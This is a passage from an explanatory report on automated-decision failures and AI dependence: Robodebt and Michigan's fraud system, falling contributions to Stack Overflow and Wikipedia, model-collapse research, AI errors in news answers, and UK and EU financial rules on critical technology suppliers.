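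Variety therefore helps only if AI advisers differ in what triggers their selling. Ten brands that all sell when volatility crosses the same threshold differ very little in this way. One brand could create more variety by giving its clients different thresholds and spreading out their trades. A regulator could ask for this now, while few agents manage wealth yet, but each firm would first have to accept that some of its clients will sell later than others in a crash.

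## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government demanded benefits back from hundreds of thousands of people, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and its software was an artificial agent, though it followed fixed rules and was much simpler than a modern AI model. In the flash crash of 2010, share prices recovered within minutes because buyers came back, but a wrong decision by a government office stands until somebody gets it reversed, and the person it harms may not know how to do that.

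The fullest account is the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview chapter.

### How a yearly income became a debt

An Australian's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office of the Department of Human Services. Employers reported wages to the tax office, and could give a single total for the whole year. Robodebt used the two sets of figures as follows:

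1. Software compared the employer's total with what the recipient had reported.
2. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the full year.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a given fortnight, the software treated the excess benefit as an overpayment.
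5. The department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send debt collectors.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in half a year of work and nothing in the other half, when she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each of its 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each fortnight she claimed. The department demands 13 × A$175 = A$2,275, or A$2,502.50 with the 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

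Somebody who secretly earned A$500 every fortnight would have the same A$13,000 on their tax record. The department therefore has a reason to look into both cases, but it can't tell from the yearly total which person was overpaid. If the student's employer had supplied the exact dates she worked, the software would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt.

People who claim benefits often have uneven earnings. An expert who reported on averaging to the Royal Commission wrote in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People could also make things worse for themselves by answering honestly. Some logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it.

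### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it had used a mismatch only as a reason for a person to investigate.

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year | 20,000 notices a week after the full launch |
| Who gathered the evidence | A compliance officer, who could question employers | The recipient |
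| Use of averaging | Limited, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the department had accepted no other evidence |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The Royal Commission described removing staff as critical to the savings the government expected. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It probably had less to gain than it thought, because officers had already examined roughly the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year, and these had probably yielded most of the money.

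Recipients were poorly placed to do the officers' work. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt.

### How errors outran correction

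In the department's 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this meant about 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the system.

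The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Many letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

In January 2017 a Centrelink employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that welfare recipients or their employers had already provided. These staff doubted the calculations but had orders not to check them, though automation bias may explain why some officials accepted the results. The government dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect in a media statement. The department nevertheless introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns.

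The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. As in San Francisco's blackout, the automation had created a demand for human help that nobody had planned for. The department went on collecting debts before these staff had caught up. If someone still receiving benefits had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days, the department began to deduct the debt automatically. Software also generated most of the orders that took money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

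Several people and institutions warned that the scheme was wrong or unlawful.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves out averaging and the legal risk |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press, charities and staff report wrong debts | The department pauses the system for improvements, then resumes |
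| During the scheme | Tribunal members set debts aside | The department corrects those cases but keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors' draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone can't prove a debt | The government stops using them as sole proof in November |

The pause in 2017 was the best chance to end the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining it, but officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice. He reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme against critics.

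The tribunal's rulings had little effect beyond the cases of people who appealed. First-level rulings were not public, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with a similar debt had won. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. Some of these deaths may have prompted a review of the individual case, but none led the department to review the whole scheme.

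### Refunds and settlements

The government announced refunds in 2020, after its lawyers advised that it would lose a class action. The later figures come from *New robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts written off, in total | A$1.751 billion |
| First class-action settlement, paid in 2022 | About A$112 million |
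| Further compensation, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the further settlement | Up to A$73.5 million |

The average refund was about A$1,960. The first settlement covered only interest on the money people had wrongly paid, and about half of them would have received less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Lawyers for the recipients later challenged that settlement because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence they had not seen when they settled. The government agreed to the further settlement on 4 September 2025, without admitting liability.

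Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), most people who had repaid a debt could choose a fixed sum between A$750 and A$1,750. People with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for injury or psychiatric illness. Services Australia says these individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

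Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package would save over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the cost of the scheme's failings at A$565 million, a figure that predates the further settlement.

### Bad leadership or bad automation

Many people would call this a failure of government rather than of automation. RMIT research fellow Nataliya Ilyushina argues in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that people misjudged what the machine could do, and that the machine itself didn't fail. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice".

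Much evidence supports this view. The software averaged incomes on its owners' instructions, and in 2015 the department had staff claim debts in much the same way without the online system. Better software would not have made either practice lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

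Automation, rather than bad leadership, explains how the scheme reached so many people so quickly. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have needed about five years to reach 99,404 people, even if every review had ended in a wrong debt. The online system reached that many within about seven months of its limited release. The department could have hired enough officers to work that fast, but their wages would have used up much of the expected saving.

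The old process would also have caught many of the errors. An officer who asked the student's employer for her payslips would have seen that she earned nothing while on benefits. The online system had no such step. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it could take only the actions its rules defined.

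Keeping the officers might not have been enough, since managers ignored the staff who noticed the errors. Still, officers can slow a scheme down by refusing to sign letters they know are wrong, while software sends the next 20,000 anyway. The decisions to break the law and to automate were also connected, because the government could get the savings it wanted only by doing without the officers' checks.

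None of this counts against using software to find cases for people to examine, as the department had done before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, which uses the scheme as a case study, reasonably argues that well-managed automation can make decisions more accurate and consistent.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The agency later reviewed about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

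A review found an error rate of 93% in cases the computer had decided, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

The difference suggests that staff prevented some errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But nearly half of the findings with staff involvement were still reversed, mainly because of averaging. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed unemployment benefit.

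Averaging accounts for roughly 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals. The other 1,920 or so, about 13% of the cases rechecked, had other reasons, such as new information from the claimant. Staff who work from the same averaged wages as the computer are a weak backup, because averaging can lead them to the same errors.

After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often didn't. Some of the claimants whose cases were reversed may have committed fraud that nobody could now prove, but the agency had still accused them without adequate evidence.

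Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called using a fully automated system for so long "completely reckless". Since August 2015 only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud, but the figures suggest that the ban on averaging mattered at least as much as this human check.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal can correct a single decision or the rule behind thousands of them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions a week, 1% of the people affected appeal, and each appeal takes 12 weeks. If the agency corrects only the decisions that people appeal, 9,900 of each week's errors remain, even if the tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If the first rulings lead the agency to stop and recheck every decision, it has about 120,000 errors to undo, but people who haven't appealed get their decisions corrected too.

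The second approach would have suited Robodebt. When every case uses the same rule, an error in that rule spreads widely, but one well-argued ruling can also reveal what is wrong with all the other cases. But the department treated each defeat as a problem with one person's evidence. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

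The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes that would help appeals correct rules as well as individual decisions:

- The tribunal should publish first-level rulings that raise important points of law, and the agency should bring such rulings to senior officials' attention.
- The agency should generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.
- People should be able to get help by phone or in person, and departments should explain in plain language how automated decisions work.
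- Frontline staff should have a way to report problems, and managers should have to respond.
- Independent experts should be able to examine the rules in the software, and a public body should have the power to audit it.

The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but on automation it promised only to consider a new legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who criticised averaging while the scheme was running, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better and might help against systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

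A later failure in Australia's welfare system supports his caution. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an automated system wrongly cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*. The system, which checks whether jobseekers attend appointments and look for work, was again ordinary automation rather than AI. A law introduced in 2022 was supposed to ensure that a person considered the jobseeker's circumstances before a cancellation, but the software cancelled these payments without that step.

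These errors averaged about eight a week, few enough to pass unnoticed among ordinary complaints. The law provided a human fallback, which would have worked if the software had kept paying people until an officer approved the cancellation. Paying all 964 people for one more fortnight while officers looked at their cases would have cost about A$530,000, at the A$550 a fortnight used in the earlier example.

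## Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and the supply of new knowledge

An old payslip could disprove a Robodebt demand because it came from an employer, not from the department's software. People also check AI answers against records that somebody else made. Volunteers write many of these records on public websites, and AI models got much of their information from the same sites. When people ask a model instead of visiting the site, fewer of them go on to contribute. That leaves less new material for training later models and for checking their answers.

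### The fall in questions at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much posting fell because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics.

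The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at Stack Overflow. This removes the effect of holidays and other events common to all the sites. By the end of April 2023, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites, and the fall averaged 15% over the first six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

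ChatGPT reduced posting by experienced users as well as beginners. Posts fell by about 22% among users with one to 100 earlier posts, by 15% among those with more than 100, and by only 8% among first-time users. Votes on new posts hardly changed, so there was no sign that the lost posts were worse than the rest. The fall was larger for widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT's training covered more fully.

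This comparison would not work today, because people in Russia and China now have good models of their own and AI has become much better at mathematics. But the number of questions on Stack Overflow has continued to fall. The counts below come from the site's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the highest year | 2,183,926 |
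| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Programmers posted 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall may be steeper.

### How much of the fall AI explains

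The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of Stack Overflow's decline to around 2014, long before ChatGPT. Many programmers found the site unfriendly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation.

The earlier decline was much slower, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, programmers would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as they did. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because people put up with an unfriendly site for longer if they have nowhere else to ask. Experienced users also have less reason to write answers when fewer people visit the site to read them.

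*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch and colleagues, also found a fall of roughly 20% at Stack Overflow within 15 weeks. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. People may go to Reddit partly for company, which a model replaces less easily than an answer about code.

Some early evidence also suggested that AI freed people to ask more original questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. These figures imply that programmers had been asking roughly 43,000 such questions a month. By July 2026 they were asking only 1,442 questions of any kind a month,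 so the original ones must have fallen by more than 96%.

Programmers who stop posting on Stack Overflow still solve new problems, and some of their solutions end up in software manuals, published code or conversations with a chatbot. A model can also learn by running code to see whether it works. But chatbot conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot, so its competitors can't train on them and the next programmer with the same problem can't find them.

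Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions is still online and is a useful fallback when an AI service goes down. A programmer who lost access to Claude on 3 September 2026 could have looked up an error in a language that has barely changed for ten years. They would have been much less likely to find answers about a tool released that summer, and few people were left on the site to answer a new question.

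### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost far less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Bots, programs that visit pages automatically, had made the fall hard to see. A surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots built to look human, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation then improved its detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August, Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports. If similar bots were already visiting in 2024, that year's count of human views still includes theirs, and the true fall is smaller than 8%.

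The Foundation blames both AI and people's habit of looking for information on social media. Changes in search are hard to separate from AI because search engines now show AI summaries above their results, which can lead even people who never open a chatbot to stop visiting Wikipedia. PPC Land reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in which these summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared.

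404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's concern that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible, since editors usually start as readers. But page views can fall without a fall in editing, because most readers never edit and those who do may be the least likely to leave.

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007, long before generative AI. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues attributed the later decline to stricter quality control, including automated tools that rejected newcomers' edits. The best evidence of a separate AI effect is a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports that it found less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The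 total number of editors could therefore stay level while some subjects lose the people who keep them up to date.

### What happens when models train on model output

If people write less, AI companies could train new models on text from older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to "model collapse". In the early stage, a model starts to lose information about rare cases. By the late stage, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

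The simplest case uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw M samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them, throw the samples away, draw M more from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a curve, measures the variance (how spread out the samples are) around the samples' own average. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small each time:

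expected variance after n rounds = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance.

With M = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 rounds, so larger training sets greatly slow the loss.

A statistician can correct this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves the same for a similar corrected estimate. The expected variance stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most. With M = 100, a typical corrected run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds.

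Rare facts can disappear much faster than the overall variance shrinks. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 sentences misses it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact never learns it, so it can't pass the fact on to the next model.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The first version scored 34, and later versions trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original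 text, the model got only slightly worse.

### What critics of model collapse found

The experiment without original text assumed that each generation discards all earlier data, which AI companies have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when new data are added to the old instead. In linear regression, a simple prediction model, the error grows with every round if generated data replace the earlier data, but if the data accumulate, it stays within about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many rounds follow.

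The bell curve shows why. If each fit uses all the samples so far, round n multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(Mn²).

With M = 100, the first round keeps 99% of the variance, the second keeps 99.75% of what remains, and the third keeps 99.89% of that. The losses shrink so quickly that 98.4% of the original variance remains after infinitely many rounds. By round 100 only 1% of the samples are real, but the early generated samples came from curves very close to the original, so they retain most of the information. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends earlier work on this case, where samples accumulate across rounds, to data with many dimensions.

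Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that model collapse is avoidable under some conditions. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies bell curves where each new batch of data mixes real and generated samples, with no way to tell them apart. It concludes that training can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks.

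*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how large the training sets must be. In the bell-curve example, suppose a modeller starts with 100 samples, then discards the old samples and doubles the number of new ones each round. This would keep about 98% of the variance, but the tenth round would require 51,200 samples.

Avoiding collapse is a fairly low standard, because a model can stop improving without collapsing. *Context Collapse* also reviews evidence that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The language models tested have also been small. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) used GPT-2, which is about the size of OPT-125m, and varied the share of training text that came from the previous model from 0% to 100%. It doesn't establish whether larger models behave the same way.

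Keeping the old data doesn't make up for the questions and answers that people haven't written since. An AI company with a complete copy of Stack Overflow from 2022 has many answers about the software of that time but none about a programming tool released in 2026. The missing questions and answers are therefore a more serious problem than model collapse, at least for a company that stores its data carefully.

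### How good advice could reduce shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues ask why people would go on contributing at all. Their model assumes that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for instance, has to understand bonds and shares in general, and also needs to know their own income and how much risk they can bear. The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
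- The effort to learn produces both kinds at once, but each person weighs only the benefit to themselves and ignores what they add to the shared stock.
- AI gives personal advice and adds no general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Good personal advice then makes learning less worthwhile, and the shared stock shrinks. Nobody has to trust the AI too much for this to happen, because each person is right to put in less effort. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, L what people's learning adds to it in one period, and D how quickly the world changes. Then

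1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + L) + D.

In the model, X = 2 gives people an 84% chance of getting the general part of a decision right. With D = 0.25, learning has to add 2 each period to keep X at that level. If AI halves what people add, X gradually falls to 1.56 and the chance falls to 79%.

Most people would accept that. Suppose a decision succeeds only if both parts are right, and the AI raises the chance of getting the personal part right from 60% to 90%. Success rises from 51% to 76% at first, then settles at 71%. People would end up making worse decisions than before they had AI only if what they add fell by about 95%, and even then they would have saved a lot of effort.

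A fall of that size is possible in the model because the decline can reinforce itself. With less general knowledge, personal knowledge is less useful, so people learn even less. Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% drop in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, general knowledge falls as AI improves but settles above zero. If the same drop cuts effort by more than 4%, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it. Once AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens to every such society, however much general knowledge it starts with. In both cases, people are better off with moderately accurate AI than with extremely accurate AI.

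### What the model leaves out

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. This is probably the most damaging of its five objections, because whether the collapse trap exists depends on the strength of that response. The fall in posting on Stack Overflow looks like a very strong response, but people who stopped posting there may have kept learning and sharing what they knew elsewhere.

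*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also disputes the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI generates some new knowledge by itself. The stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, but the other results hold as long as AI's contribution is not a perfect substitute for human effort. The remaining objections are that the model divides knowledge too rigidly, that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that its remedy is politically unrealistic.

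In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike and that generations never overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and some people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Stack Overflow depended heavily on such people. They could slow a collapse, but they can't pass on knowledge of a tool that appeared after they stopped learning.

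One remedy is to limit how accurate AI may be, though *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this unrealistic. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on agentic AI while people rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. A government would have to order worse medical or financial advice for people today, based on a threshold that nobody has measured. The paper's model also supports the much easier policy of helping people pool what they learn. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off and lets society tolerate more accurate AI before knowledge collapses. But once the pool is large, the tolerable accuracy grows slowly, rising by about the same amount each time the pool doubles.

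### Errors in AI answers about the news

To measure how often AI answers go wrong when the facts are recent, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing, in 31% of answers, which included false claims attributed to broadcasters that had never made them. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* also reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Its headline is slightly misleading, because an answer with a missing source may still be correct.

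Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, which found significant problems in 51% of answers. The comparable figure in the new study was 37%, according to ASIS International. The companies have replaced their models several times since, so the 2025 rates may be too high for today's assistants. The broadcasters compete with these products for an audience, but they were well placed to know what their own reports said.

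### How one error becomes several sources

An invented claim is easy to catch while it appears in only one place, but harder once others repeat it. Suppose an assistant wrongly reports that a city has closed a bridge, and names a broadcaster as its source. A blogger repeats the claim and credits the broadcaster. A local website rewrites the post without crediting the blog. A second assistant then finds both pages and reports that two sources confirm the closure. If the pages later become training data, a future model may repeat the claim without citing a source.

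This also happened before AI, but more slowly. In 2008, as a joke, a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia to say that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers used the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as evidence for it, as The New Yorker reported in 2014.

People become too confident when they mistake copies for independent sources. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each source is right 80% of the time. Three independent sources that agree raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, so the claim is about 98% likely to be true. If all three copied the same page, the odds are only 4 to 1. A reader who thinks they are independent will be wrong one time in five while expecting to be wrong about one time in 65. As with backup equipment, extra copies add little if they share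 a cause of failure. A monoculture makes this worse, because many people can separately ask the same model, get the same wrong answer, and then seem to confirm one another.

Pooling knowledge through AI carries a risk that the knowledge-collapse model leaves out, because its shared pool contains only people's own findings. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a system that learns from people's beliefs and also influences them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. A slower system gives people more time to find their own evidence before the AI repeats their beliefs back to them. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system also makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

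Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about which text their models produced, so that others can leave it out of their training data. That would help with text copied straight from a model, but it would miss a false claim that a blogger has rewritten in their own words, because a human wrote that text. A fact-checker has to trace each claim back to whoever first observed it, and count everyone who only repeated it as the same source. For the bridge, that means phoning the city or sending somebody to look.

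## Financial rules for surviving the loss of a supplier

Banks and insurers must by law keep their most important services going when something they depend on fails, whereas nobody has a legal duty to keep Stack Overflow supplied with answers. The British and European rules for financial firms cover any technology that these services need, including an AI model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, doesn't plan to write separate rules for AI because it thinks the technology changes too fast.

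### The British method

The FCA runs the British regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm has to take four steps:

1. Name its important business services. A service is something a customer uses, such as making a payment, and not a department or a computer system.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each service, which is the longest or largest disruption that would be tolerable.
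3. Map what the service needs, including staff, software, data and suppliers.
4. Test whether the service would stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, such as the loss of a main supplier.

The transitional period for firms to prepare ended in 2025. The fourth step separates resilience from reliability because its test starts with the supplier already gone, so a supplier's low failure rate doesn't improve the result.

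### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their information and communication technology (ICT), test it, report major incidents and control their suppliers. Firms exercise much of that control through contracts. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026), these must include terms on disaster recovery, the return of the firm's data, audits and the right to leave. A supplier that supports a critical function must also take part in simulated attacks on its systems.

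The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets, known as the ESAs, now publish yearly figures on major technology incidents at financial firms. Firms reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them, or roughly 980, began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Cybersecurity accounted for only about 10%. Two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption.

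These are counts of reports, not of separate faults, so one fault can appear many times. For example, an outage of the central banks' TARGET payment services in February 2025 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April each led many firms to file reports.

### Which suppliers the authorities oversee

A single bank has little power over a company the size of Amazon, and it can't see how many other banks depend on the same data centre. Both regimes therefore let the authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

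Financial firms in the EU keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities design​ate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities used these registers to judge how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it, then gave the suppliers a chance to respond. In Britain, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designates critical suppliers. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

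| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Examples of others | Bloomberg, IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom | Bloomberg, BlackRock, Form3 |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains the full European list. Britain first designated the four cloud companies, then the other five on 17 November 2026, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). British regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to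 boost financial system resilience*.

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore outside both regimes. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds. It is unclear whether British regulators will examine those models, because HM Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names the companies but not the services.

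Designation doesn't prevent outages. Google and Microsoft were already on both lists when Google's cloud failed for hours in October 2026, affecting several European financial firms, and when Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Oversight may help a supplier recover sooner, but a bank still needs an alternative to use in the meantime. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank concluded financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software.

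Clancy and Pielichata (January 2026) also reported, in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, that European regulators could have limited control over American companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

### What British officials concluded about AI

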